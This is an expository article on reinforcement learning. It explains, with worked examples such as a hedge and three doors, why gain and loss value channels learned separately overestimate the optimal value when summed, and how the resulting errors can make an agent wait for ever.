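# Why separately learned gain and loss values cannot simply be summed for control

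## How an agent learns values, and why one might split gains from losses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent learns, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The agent may be a program playing a game, a robot or, in models of behaviour, an animal. Most systems score gains as positive numbers and losses as negative ones on a single scale, and learn one prediction of the total still to come. Some researchers instead train separate predictions of future gains and future losses, and have the agent choose the action with the highest predicted gains minus predicted losses. This difference is exact if both predictions assume the same future behaviour, but it is generally wrong if one assumes that gains alone will decide every later action and the other assumes that losses alone will.

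### States, rewards and values

A hungry animal is in a field, with food on the far side of a thorn hedge. A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that still matters for the future. The three states here are in the field, at the hedge, and behind the hedge. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. In the field the animal can approach the hedge or go home; at the hedge it can push through or go home; behind the hedge it can only eat. Each action leads to a next state and yields a *reward*, a single number. Pushing through the thorns yields −4, eating yields +10, and everything else yields 0. The episode ends when the animal eats or goes home.

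The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, an animal that starts at the hedge, pushes through and eats has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. If it starts one step earlier, in the field, the same plan has a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

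A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The *Q-value* of an action, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy π. An action therefore has a Q-value only once the policy that follows it is specified. For example, approaching the hedge is worth 4.5 if the animal will then push through, 0 if it will go home, and 2.25 if it is equally likely to do either.

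An agent with Q-values can act on them without further planning. The *greedy* choice in a state is the action with the highest Q-value there.

### The two Bellman equations

The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state on. Q-values therefore obey a recursion, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a fixed policy π it reads

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big],$$

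where *s′* is the next state, *a′* runs over the actions available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever chance there is in the environment. The sum weights each next action by the probability that the policy takes it.

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return from every state. Its Q-values, written $Q^*$, obey a second equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big].$$

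Only this second equation contains a maximum. At the hedge, pushing through has a value of 5 and going home has a value of 0. Averaging over the coin-tossing policy gives 2.5, while taking the maximum gives 5 and ignores going home. With a single stream of reward, taking the maximum is harmless and makes the policy optimal. It becomes a problem when gains and losses are learned separately, because the action with the highest value in one channel may not have the highest value in the other.

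### Learning from experience

An agent seldom knows the probabilities in these equations, so it cannot just solve them. It keeps an estimate for each state and action instead, and after every step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a *target*:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,\text{target}-Q(s,a)\,].$$

Two standard algorithms differ only in the target. *Sarsa*, which stands for state, action, reward, state, action, uses $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. *Q-learning* uses $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, regardless of which action the agent takes next.

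Suppose the animal already has the right values at the hedge. It walks up from the field and then, to try something different, goes home. Sarsa's target for approaching is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because it uses the value of the best next action even though the animal took the other one. Sarsa is called *on-policy* because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is *off-policy*, since it estimates the value of the greedy policy while the agent may be following a different one.

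Neither target is always the right one. In a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa finds a longer path away from the edge and loses fewer points as long as the random moves continue. Q-learning does worse because its values are accurate for an agent that never moves at random.

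Off-policy learning is still useful in practice because one stream of experience can train many predictions at once, each about a different way of behaving. Designs with several value functions rely on this.

### Two channels and an arbitrator

The split itself takes one line. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$r^{+}=\max(r,0),\qquad r^{-}=\min(r,0).$$

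Eating gives $r^+=10$ and $r^-=0$; the thorns give $r^+=0$ and $r^-=-4$. The two parts always add up to the original reward, so the split loses no information about that reward. But the split applies to the net reward of each step. If the scratch and the meal came on the same step, the reward would be +6 and the loss part would be zero, so it would not include the scratch. A designer who wants to count the scratch as a loss has to separate it from the meal before adding up the step's reward.

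A *channel* is one component of the reward together with the Q-values that the agent learns for it. The *gain channel* learns from $r^+$, and the *loss channel* learns from $-r^-$, so losses are positive amounts that the agent subtracts. (Many papers keep losses negative and add the two channels, which is the same arithmetic.) An early design of this kind, in *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013), used one model to predict future reward and another to predict future punishment.

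Splitting by sign is a special case of a more general scheme. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. At every step, each subagent sends a Q-value for every possible action to a central *arbitrator*, which picks the action with the largest sum. The environment then returns a new state and a separate reward for each subagent, and each subagent updates its own Q-values. The policy that results from the arbitrator's choices is called the *joint policy*. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists separate tables, separate neural networks, and separate output heads on one shared network as ways to build the subagents, so they need not be separate programs.

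Each channel sends the arbitrator a Q-value for every action because a single recommendation from each might not settle the choice. At the hedge, the gain channel has 9 for pushing through (a meal of 10, one step away) and 0 for going home. The loss channel has 4 and 0. If each channel sent only its preferred action, the arbitrator would have one vote for each action and no way to break the tie. With the Q-values, it computes 9 − 4 = 5 for pushing through and 0 for going home, so the animal pushes through. The arbitrator could also use other rules. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), which calls the channels advisors and the arbitrator an aggregator, mentions voting schemes and probabilistic mixtures alongside weighted sums. Sums are the natural starting point because the rewards themselves add.

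### Why anyone would split the reward

One reason to split gains from losses comes from biology. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), which introduced the MaxPain algorithm, begins by contrasting robots, which usually have a single controller that treats punishment as negative reward, with brains, which some evidence suggests have a separate punishment system. This may be partly because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The question is whether separation also makes sense for a machine, which can represent negative values directly.

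The evidence for two systems is decent but partial. Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 20 people with epilepsy as they learned which symbols tended to win them a euro and which tended to lose them one. They looked for prediction errors, the gaps between an outcome and what the person expected. Several regions carried both kinds, but reward errors were clearer in the ventromedial prefrontal and lateral orbitofrontal cortex, and punishment errors in the anterior insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Combrisson, Basanisi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning*, analysed 16 patients from the same experiment and found that single regions mix the two signals, and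 that reward and punishment learning differed more clearly in which regions shared information with each other.

The systems for learning about gains and losses seem to be only partly separate, because they interact. In the three studies of *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, punishments strengthened learning from rewards, while rewards had no comparable effect on learning from punishments. Learning about losses may itself involve more than one system. In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, prediction errors about received pain appeared mainly in subcortical and limbic regions, while those about avoided pain appeared mainly in frontal and parietal cortex. In the task of Gueguen and colleagues, each choice led directly to its outcome without further decisions, so the recordings cannot show what assumptions about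 later behaviour such signals would reflect in a longer task.

Splitting the reward can also make learning easier. A neural network has to approximate the value function, and van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that the value of one reward component is often much simpler than the value of the total reward, because it depends on only a few features of the state. In one of their test tasks, fruit may appear at ten places on a grid. The value of the whole task depends on the player's position and all ten places, whereas the value of a single fruit can depend on just the position and that one place. Splitting rewards into gains and losses gives only two channels, so it will usually simplify learning less, though a channel for thorns could at least ignore where the food is.

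Splitting gains from losses can also make an agent's choices easier to explain. A single Q-value doesn't show the trade-off behind it. The animal's 4.5 for approaching could be a meal worth 8.1 minus thorns worth 3.6, or a smaller meal with no thorns. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues describe a racing agent that swerves, where an observer cannot tell whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. They compare two actions channel by channel to show which rewards favour which action. This explanation is misleading if a channel's values describe behaviour that the agent will never follow.

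MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same numbers for debugging, for instance to find a reward component that discourages exploration. They also acknowledge the drawback that the agent must learn many predictions instead of one. Their most direct conversion of a standard algorithm did significantly worse than the original across eight benchmark tasks, and they needed two changes to the training to make up the difference.

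None of these motives determines how to train the channels. According to Wang and Uchibe, existing reward–punishment methods mostly optimise the two sides independently and let them interact only when the agent combines their values, or through a general push towards varied behaviour. Each channel's learning target contains a next action *a′*, and the designer must decide how to choose it. It can be the action that best suits the channel's own reward, which gives *channel-greedy values*; Laroche and colleagues call this egocentric planning. It can be the action that the arbitrator would choose, which they call empathic. Or the target can average over all actions as if later behaviour were random, which they call agnostic. The difference in code is tiny, and Juozapaitis and colleagues print three algorithms as a single listing in which only the line that picks *a′* changes.

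If the animal in the field will push through the hedge, approaching has a value of 8.1 in the gain channel and 3.6 in the loss channel. If it will go home, both values are 0. A policy chosen only to get food would push through, and one chosen only to avoid thorns would go home, but the animal can do only one. We therefore have to decide which future each channel should assume when it predicts.

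## Why values add for a fixed policy but not under maximization

For any policy that the gain and loss channels share, the gain value minus the loss value is exactly the policy's net value. If each channel instead predicts for the policy that is best for that channel alone, the difference can overestimate the best net value that any single policy can achieve, but never underestimate it.

### Additivity for a fixed policy

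Write $g_t$ for the gain and $\ell_t$ for the loss at step *t*, both as positive amounts, so that the reward is $r_t=g_t-\ell_t$. The agent starts in state *s*, takes action *a* and then follows the policy π. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}(g_t-\ell_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}g_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\ell_t\Big]=Q^{\pi}_{\text{gain}}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_{\text{loss}}(s,a).$$

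The outer equalities hold by the definition of a Q-value. The middle one holds because expectation is linear, so the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. This is true even when the two quantities depend on each other, as when an animal cannot reach its food without being scratched. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same result for any weighted sum of reward components, and van Seijen and colleagues write it out for a policy that picks every action at random.

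If the animal in the field will toss a coin at the hedge, the gain channel's value is half of 8.1, or 4.05, and the loss channel's value is half of 3.6, or 1.8. Their difference is 2.25, the same value that a single channel would learn.

The middle step requires both averages to run over the same futures and use the same discount factor. If gains are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step and losses by 0.5, the difference isn't the Q-value of the total reward under either discount. The step also works only for averages. Suppose a coin toss brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 on heads, and nothing on tails. The net result is always 0, so it has no variance, while each channel has a variance of 25. An agent that cares about variance therefore cannot subtract one channel's figure from the other's. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning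 with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, remark that risk-sensitive objectives generally lack the additive structure that the best results for ordinary returns rely on.

### The optimum of a sum is at most the sum of the optima

Now suppose each channel learns channel-greedy values. For the animal in the field, the gain channel learns a value of 8.1 for approaching and the loss channel learns 0. The difference is 8.1, but the best the animal can do is 4.5, because it can't eat the food behind the hedge without going through the hedge.

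The error is always in this direction. For the proof it is easier to treat the loss channel as a channel with negative rewards, so that the channels' rewards $r_i$ simply add up to *r*. Let $Q_i^{*}$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve in channel *i*. No single policy π can beat it, so $Q_i^{\pi}\le Q_i^{*}$ for every channel. Adding these inequalities and using additivity gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_i Q_i^{*}(s,a).$$

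The right-hand side does not depend on π. The inequality therefore also holds for the policy that is best for the total reward:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_i Q_i^{*}(s,a).$$

On the left, one policy has to serve all the channels. On the right, each channel has a policy to itself.

Singh and Cohn proved this old result in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* for an agent with several simultaneous tasks, such as a mail robot that must deliver letters, avoid people and keep its battery charged. If the agent could choose an action for each task independently, the best total would equal the sum of the separate optima. Any constraint that links the choices cannot raise this total and may lower it. An agent with a gain channel and a loss channel is under the tightest possible constraint, since both channels must use the same action.

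*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) gives the inequality for weighted sums with nonnegative weights. Laroche and colleagues find the same inequality in a single step of the Bellman equation. The correct target sums the channels' values for each next action, then takes the maximum over actions. Channel-greedy learning takes the maximum in each channel separately and then sums, and a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum.

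More training does not help. An animal with unlimited experience of the field would only become more certain of 8.1, because under suitable conditions each channel converges to its own optimal values. As Laroche and colleagues point out, convergence does not guarantee that the result is optimal.

### Optimal value is convex in the reward

The same inequality has a geometric form. Keep the environment fixed and let the reward function vary. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward: double the reward and the value doubles, add two rewards and the values add. The optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, one for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. For any two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ and any λ between 0 and 1,

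$$Q^{*}_{\lambda r_1+(1-\lambda)r_2}\;\le\;\lambda\,Q^{*}_{r_1}+(1-\lambda)\,Q^{*}_{r_2}.$$

To prove the inequality, let π be optimal for the mixed reward. Since values add for a fixed policy, the value of π is $\lambda Q^{\pi}_{r_1}+(1-\lambda)Q^{\pi}_{r_2}$, and neither term can exceed the corresponding term in $\lambda Q^{*}_{r_1}+(1-\lambda)Q^{*}_{r_2}$, where each reward is maximized separately.

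Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward. The thesis also contains a proof, credited to Jacob Stavrianos, that optimal value is sublinear, meaning that scaling the reward by a positive number scales the value by the same factor, and that the value of a sum is at most the sum of the values. The corollary that follows mistakenly calls optimal value "concave", but sublinearity implies convexity. For example, if an agent chooses between two buttons and only one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0, the optimal value is 1, whichever button gives the reward. Under the average of these two reward functions, each button gives ½, so the optimal value is ½. If optimal value were concave, it would have to be at least 1 here.

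The hedge example shows the convexity. A weight *w* multiplies the loss, so a larger *w* means a more painful hedge. In the field, the plan to push through is worth 8.1 − 3.6*w*, and going home is worth 0. The optimal value is the larger of the two, so it falls in a straight line until *w* reaches 2.25 and then stays at 0, with a kink where the best policy changes from pushing through to going home.

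The kink explains why MacGlashan and colleagues warn that their method's channel values cannot be used to predict what an agent would achieve after it adapts to new weights. Additivity lets a designer change the weights and calculate the new value of the *current* policy without further learning. With *w* = 3, the plan to push through is worth 8.1 − 10.8 = −2.7, but an agent retrained with that weight would go home and get 0.

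### When the sum is exact, and when only the ranking survives

The sum of channel-greedy values is exact for an action if and only if some single policy is optimal for every channel after that action. If such a policy exists, its total value is $\sum_i Q_i^{*}$, so the optimal total value is at least that large, and we already know that it is no larger. Conversely, suppose the sum is exact, and let π be a policy that is optimal for the total reward. Then $\sum_i Q_i^{\pi} = \sum_i Q_i^{*}$. Since no $Q_i^{\pi}$ exceeds $Q_i^{*}$, the two must be equal for every channel, so π is optimal for every channel.

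The channels only have to share an optimal policy in the states that the agent can reach after the action, not in every state. They can also rank actions differently, as long as ties leave at least one action that is optimal for both. If a detour around the thorns took no extra time, both routes would have the same gain value, the detour would have the better loss value, and the sum would be exact.

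An agent does not need exact values to act well, however. As van Seijen and colleagues observe, two very different value functions can lead to the same greedy policy. Let *e*(*a*) be the amount by which the summed values overestimate action *a*, and let $a^{*}$ be the best action. The agent still chooses $a^{*}$ over a rival *b* if

$$e(b)-e(a^{*})\;<\;Q^{*}(s,a^{*})-Q^{*}(s,b).$$

An overestimate that is the same for all actions therefore doesn't change which action ranks highest, and neither does a difference in overestimates that is smaller than the gap between the true values. The animal in the field, for example, overestimates the value of approaching by 3.6, but approaching really is better than going home, so it still makes the right choice.

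In one-step problems, the difference between the gain and loss values always ranks actions correctly. If an action ends the episode, its Q-value in each channel is just the immediate gain or loss. There are no later choices where the channels could favor different actions, so the difference is correct for every action. The same holds for the last real choice in a longer problem. At the hedge, the animal's values for both actions are correct, but the value of the *state* is wrong. The gain channel's best value there is 9 and the loss channel's is 0, and their difference of 9 is not the value of either action. The error affects the agent's decisions one step earlier, when each channel uses its own best value as part of its learning target.

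How often summing preserves the ranking is an empirical question. In an early test, Singh and Cohn placed an agent on a small grid with a predator and a piece of food. The agent earned 0.5 for each step it avoided the predator and 1 for each piece of food. Each task had 625 states, and value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, solved either one in fewer than 5,000 updates. The combined task had 15,625 states and took about a million updates. Adding the two separate solutions and acting greedily on the sum required no further computation, but the agent performed well below the optimum.

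### Bounds from above and below

The optimal value for a reward of −ℓ is minus the least loss that any policy can achieve. By the general inequality, the best gain minus the least loss is therefore an upper bound on the true optimum.

There is also a bound from below. Take the policy that maximises gains and ignores losses. The optimal policy does at least as well as this one on the total reward, and this one cannot lose more than the greatest loss that any policy incurs. Together,

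$$\max_{\pi}Q^{\pi}_{\text{gain}}-\max_{\pi}Q^{\pi}_{\text{loss}}\;\le\;Q^{*}\;\le\;\max_{\pi}Q^{\pi}_{\text{gain}}-\min_{\pi}Q^{\pi}_{\text{loss}},$$

where every term refers to the same state and action. The best gain minus the greatest loss is never above the true optimum.

The two bounds differ by the greatest loss minus the least loss, which is the part of the loss that later behaviour can affect. If all the losses ahead are unavoidable, the bounds are equal and exact. For the animal in the field, the bounds are 8.1 − 3.6 = 4.5 and 8.1 − 0 = 8.1. The lower bound is exact in this case because the policy that leads to the food also leads to the scratches.

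A small choice in the code determines which bound the designer gets. If losses are recorded as positive numbers and the loss channel uses the Q-learning target with its maximum, the channel learns the greatest loss. To learn the least loss, it needs either a minimum in the target or negative rewards with a maximum. Flipping the sign after training does not turn one into the other, because a channel trained to estimate the greatest loss contains no estimate of the least.

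Singh and Cohn used bounds to rule out actions rather than to choose them directly. An action cannot be optimal if its upper bound is below another action's lower bound, so the agent can discard it. Their algorithm starts from the separate solutions, discards actions where it can, and tightens the remaining bounds by computation on the combined task. In the predator problem, it reached the optimum with four to five times fewer updates than solving the combined task from scratch. Their lower bound was the largest single component value, which is valid only because all their payoffs were zero or positive. A loss channel violates that assumption, so a gain–loss agent would need the lower bound given above.

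### Three doors

Choosing actions by either bound can lead to a bad choice. For example, suppose an agent must open one of three doors, with no discounting. Doors A and B each lead to one more choice, and door C ends the episode immediately.

| Door | Next choice | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Press on | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| A | Retreat | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| B | Careful step | 10 | 0 | 10 |
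| B | Careless step | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| C | None | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that chooses well would retreat after opening A and step carefully after opening B. The true values are therefore −8 for A, 10 for B and 3 for C, and the agent should open B.

If the agent subtracts the least loss from the best gain, it values door A at 20 − 8 = 12, where the 20 comes from pressing on and the 8 from retreating. It values door B at 10 − 0 = 10, which is correct because the careful step is best for both channels, and door C at 3. The agent therefore opens A. Inside, it faces a final choice between pressing on and retreating, which it correctly values at −10 and −8. It retreats and ends with −8.

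The 12 would be correct if the agent learned the result of a coin toss after opening door A. On heads only gains would count, and on tails only losses would, with either one doubled so that the average reward stayed the same. The agent would press on after heads and get 40, and retreat after tails and lose 16, for an average of 12. Turner proves more generally that learning the reward function before acting never lowers an optimal agent's expected value. Adding channel-greedy values includes the benefit of this information even though the agent never receives it.

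Subtracting the greatest loss causes the opposite error. Door A gets 20 − 30 = −10, which is close to its true value. Door B gets 10 − 20 = −10, because the calculation combines the gain from the careful step with the loss from the careless one. The agent avoids B because of a careless step it would not take, and opens C instead. It gets 3, which is much better than −8 but still 7 less than the best result.

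Both of these rules combine values from different policies. If both channels use the same policy, their values add, but the agent may still choose badly. Suppose the policy chooses at random behind each door. Door A has an average gain of 10 and an average loss of 19, for a total of −9. Door B has an average gain of 5 and an average loss of 10, for a total of −5. These totals are the random policy's exact values, and an agent that acts on them opens C. Laroche and colleagues note that acting greedily on a random policy's values is only certain to do better than acting at random.

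The channels need to predict gain and loss under the policy the agent will actually follow. Behind A, the arbitrator would retreat, so the gain is 0 and the loss is 8. Behind B, it would step carefully, so the gain is 10 and the loss is 0. Gain minus loss is therefore −8, 10 and 3, all correct, so the agent opens B.

| Future behaviour that the values describe | A | B | C | Door opened | Result |
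|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gain, least loss | 12 | 10 | 3 | A | −8 |
| Best gain, greatest loss | −10 | −10 | 3 | C | 3 |
| Random policy | −9 | −5 | 3 | C | 3 |
| Joint policy | −8 | 10 | 3 | B | 10 |

In this example the joint policy is easy to find because we can work out the last choices first. In general, the arbitrator's choices and the channel values depend on each other, but Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every channel learns by Sarsa.

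The agent could not have used the two bounds to find the best door either. They place door A between −10 and 12, door B between −10 and 10, and door C at exactly 3. The ranges for A and B both extend above and below 3, so the agent can't rule out any door without working out which gains and losses go together.

### How much the agent can lose

The agent's *shortfall* is the optimal value minus the value of the policy it actually follows. With the first rule in the table, the shortfall is 10 − (−8) = 18. Multiplying every number in the example by 1,000 leaves the agent's choice unchanged but raises the shortfall to 18,000.

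The shortfall can also grow while doors B and C stay as they are, so its growth is not just a change of units. Suppose retreating behind door A brings a loss of *m*, and pressing on brings a gain of *m* + 12 and a loss of 2*m* + 14. The original example has *m* = 8. The best gain minus the least loss is always 12, so the agent opens A. Inside, pressing on totals −*m* − 2 and retreating totals −*m*, so the agent retreats. Its shortfall is 10 + *m*, and *m* can be as large as we like. The shortfall under the pessimistic rule has no fixed limit either. Suppose the careful step behind B gains *y* and the careless one loses 2*y*, with *y* above 3. The rule then gives B a value of −*y*, so the agent opens C and falls short by *y* − 3.

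A limit exists only in relation to the size of the errors. The standard result is from Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. If every estimated Q-value is within ε of the true optimal one, the greedy policy's shortfall from any state is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let *a* be the best action in some state and *b* the action the agent chooses. The estimate for *b* is at least as high as the estimate for *a*. Since *b* may be overestimated by up to ε and *a* underestimated by up to ε, the true value of *b* can be at most 2ε lower than that of *a*. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the limit is 20ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 200ε.

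If the agent instead estimates state values and knows the rewards and transition probabilities, the limit is slightly lower, at 2γε/(1 − γ). Mortensen and Talebi prove this version for a family of risk measures that includes the ordinary average. The formula does not apply without discounting, because 1 − γ is then zero. But the same argument gives a limit of 2ε*N* for a problem that ends after *N* decisions, and Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds for such problems exist in the literature.

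The factor of 2 is unnecessary for summed channel-greedy values. Their errors are all overestimates, so the agent can overrate *b* but cannot underrate *a*, and each decision loses at most ε. At the three doors, the largest error is 20, for door A, and the last choices have no error. The shortfall at the first decision is therefore at most 20, compared with 40 under the general bound, and the actual shortfall is 18.

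There is a practical difficulty with ε, which Singh and Yee acknowledge: measuring it requires the true optimal values, and an agent that had those would not need the estimates. They suggest bounding ε by how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. For separate channels that quantity has a simple meaning. Define the disagreement in a state *s′* as

$$D(s')=\sum_i\max_{a'}Q_i^{*}(s',a')-\max_{a'}\sum_iQ_i^{*}(s',a').$$

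It is zero if one action is best for every channel and positive otherwise. Behind door A it is 12 − (−8) = 20, and behind door B it is 0. An arbitrator can compute it directly, because it already receives all the Q-values. Now write $Q_{\Sigma}$ for the sum of the channel-greedy values. Adding up the channels' Bellman equations gives

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma D(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\Sigma}(s',a')\Big].$$

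This is the ordinary equation for optimal values with an extra reward of γ*D*(*s′*). The agent therefore behaves optimally for an unintended task, in which it earns a bonus whenever it enters a state where its channels disagree. Adamczyk and colleagues use a correction of this kind to derive a lower bound on the true optimum.

The bonus also gives a better limit on the shortfall. In the task with bonuses, the agent's policy does at least as well as the policy that is optimal for the real reward. Take the bonuses away, and the agent can fall behind by no more than the bonuses it collected. If $D_{\max}$ is the largest disagreement in any state, the shortfall is at most

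$$\frac{\gamma D_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At the doors, the agent collects one bonus of 20 and falls short by 18. The limit on this shortfall is much larger in longer problems, because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly. If it can stay in a state where the channels disagree, it receives the bonus at every step, and waiting there may have a higher summed value than any action that makes progress.

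## How summed values can make an agent wait for ever

An agent that waits because of its summed values faces the same choice with the same values on the next step, so it waits again. Laroche and colleagues call a state where this happens an *attractor*.

### Two goals, one of which the agent can have

The simplest case has one state and three actions. The agent can wait for no reward, go to goal 1 for a reward of $r_1$, or go to goal 2 for a reward of $r_2$. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Each goal has its own channel, whose learning target is computed as if the agent will go to that goal on the next step.

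| Action | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $\gamma r_1$ | $\gamma r_2$ | $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$ |
| Goal 1 | $r_1$ | 0 | $r_1$ |
| Goal 2 | 0 | $r_2$ | $r_2$ |

Waiting has the highest sum when

$$\gamma>\frac{\max(r_1,r_2)}{r_1+r_2},$$

that is, when γ exceeds the larger reward's share of the total. With rewards of 10 and 5 the threshold is two thirds. At γ = 0.9, waiting scores 13.5 and the better goal scores 10. Waiting one step and then taking the better goal is really worth 9, and waiting for ever is worth 0.

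The agent does not learn from experience that waiting gets it nothing, because the channels learn off-policy. After each wait, channel 1's target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is already its estimate for waiting. Channel 2's target also matches its estimate, so the summed value of waiting stays at 13.5 however many times the agent waits.

### Why this is not indecision

The case resembles the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) treats the puzzle as a physics problem. If the donkey's later position depends continuously on where it starts, then however long it is given, there are starting points from which it will not have reached a bale. But the range of such points is so narrow that a donkey has a negligible chance of starting in it, and random disturbances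 make it impossible to starve one on purpose.

An attractor can form even when the rewards are unequal. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 10 and 5, waiting scores 3.5 more than taking the larger reward. At this discount factor, the agent waits whenever the larger reward is at most nine times the smaller. Breaking ties at random does not help. Even when the two goals tie, both score less than waiting, so the agent chooses neither.

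In this small example, an agent that occasionally acts at random will eventually reach a goal, because a single random action is enough. But when a goal is several steps away, the agent may undo a random step with its next deliberate one, as happens in the fruit example below.

### A hedge that the agent never crosses

An agent with a gain channel and a loss channel can wait for ever even when it has only one goal. Suppose that crossing a hedge immediately brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 3 and ends the episode. The agent can also wait in front of the hedge without loss, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

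| Action | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The gain channel gives waiting a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, calculated as if the agent will cross on the next step, while the loss channel gives it a value of 0, calculated as if the agent will never cross. No policy can do both, but the agent acts on the sum of the two values. It keeps waiting, never reaches the meal, and gets 0 instead of 7.

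The bonus from the previous section accounts for all of the 9. In front of the hedge, the channels' separate best values sum to 10 and the best sum for a single action is 9, so the disagreement *D* is 1. The agent behaves as though it received a reward of γ*D* = 0.9 for every step it waits, and a reward of 0.9 per step for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

Now let the gain be *g* and the loss ℓ. Crossing scores *g* − ℓ and waiting scores γ*g*, so the agent waits if ℓ > (1 − γ)*g*. Crossing is worthwhile if ℓ < *g*. The agent therefore wrongly refuses to cross whenever

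$$(1-\gamma)\,g<\ell<g.$$

For a gain of 10 and γ = 0.9, the agent wrongly waits for ever at any loss between 1 and 10. At γ = 0.99, it does so at any loss between 0.1 and 10. It crosses when the loss is below this range, and it is right to stay out when the loss exceeds the gain. A more far-sighted agent, with γ closer to 1, is therefore stopped by smaller losses.

For a fixed gain and loss, the agent waits when γ > 1 − ℓ/*g*. This threshold can be much lower than in the two-goal case, where it is never below one half. If the loss is 8 and the gain is 10, the agent waits at any γ above 0.2.

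A large enough penalty for waiting can make the agent cross. With a penalty of *c* per step, the total discounted penalty for waiting for ever is *c*/(1 − γ), or 10*c* here, so waiting scores 9 − 10*c*. The agent crosses once *c* is above 0.2. If the loss were 6 instead of 3, *c* would have to exceed 0.5, so the designer needs some idea of how large the losses are.

### The definition

Write losses as negative rewards again, so that the channels' values add up. A state *s* is an attractor if

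$$\max_a\sum_i Q_i^{*}(s,a)\;<\;\gamma\sum_i\max_a Q_i^{*}(s,a).$$

The left side is the highest summed value of any action other than waiting. The right side is the summed value of waiting one step without penalty, calculated as if each channel's own best action came next. At the hedge, the inequality holds because 7 < 0.9 × (10 + 0) = 9.

Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is an attractor if and only if the agent would choose to stay there if it could. If the state had an extra action that kept the agent there and gave no reward, that action would be worth γ times the state's best value in each channel. Its summed value would then equal the right-hand side of the inequality, so it would beat all the other actions exactly when the inequality holds.

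If waiting is already one of the actions, the maximum on the left of the inequality has to leave it out, or the left side could never be smaller than the right. (The first version of the paper, posted by Laroche and colleagues in April 2017, avoids this problem by using ≤ instead of <.) The maxima on the right, however, should include waiting even if the agent cannot wait. Suppose crossing is the only action at the hedge. The loss channel's best value is then −3, and the inequality fails because 7 is more than 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3. But if we add a waiting action, the loss channel's best value rises to 0, waiting scores 9, and the agent stays. The proof assumes that the extra action leaves each channel's best value unchanged, which is true when no reward is negative but can fail for a loss channel.

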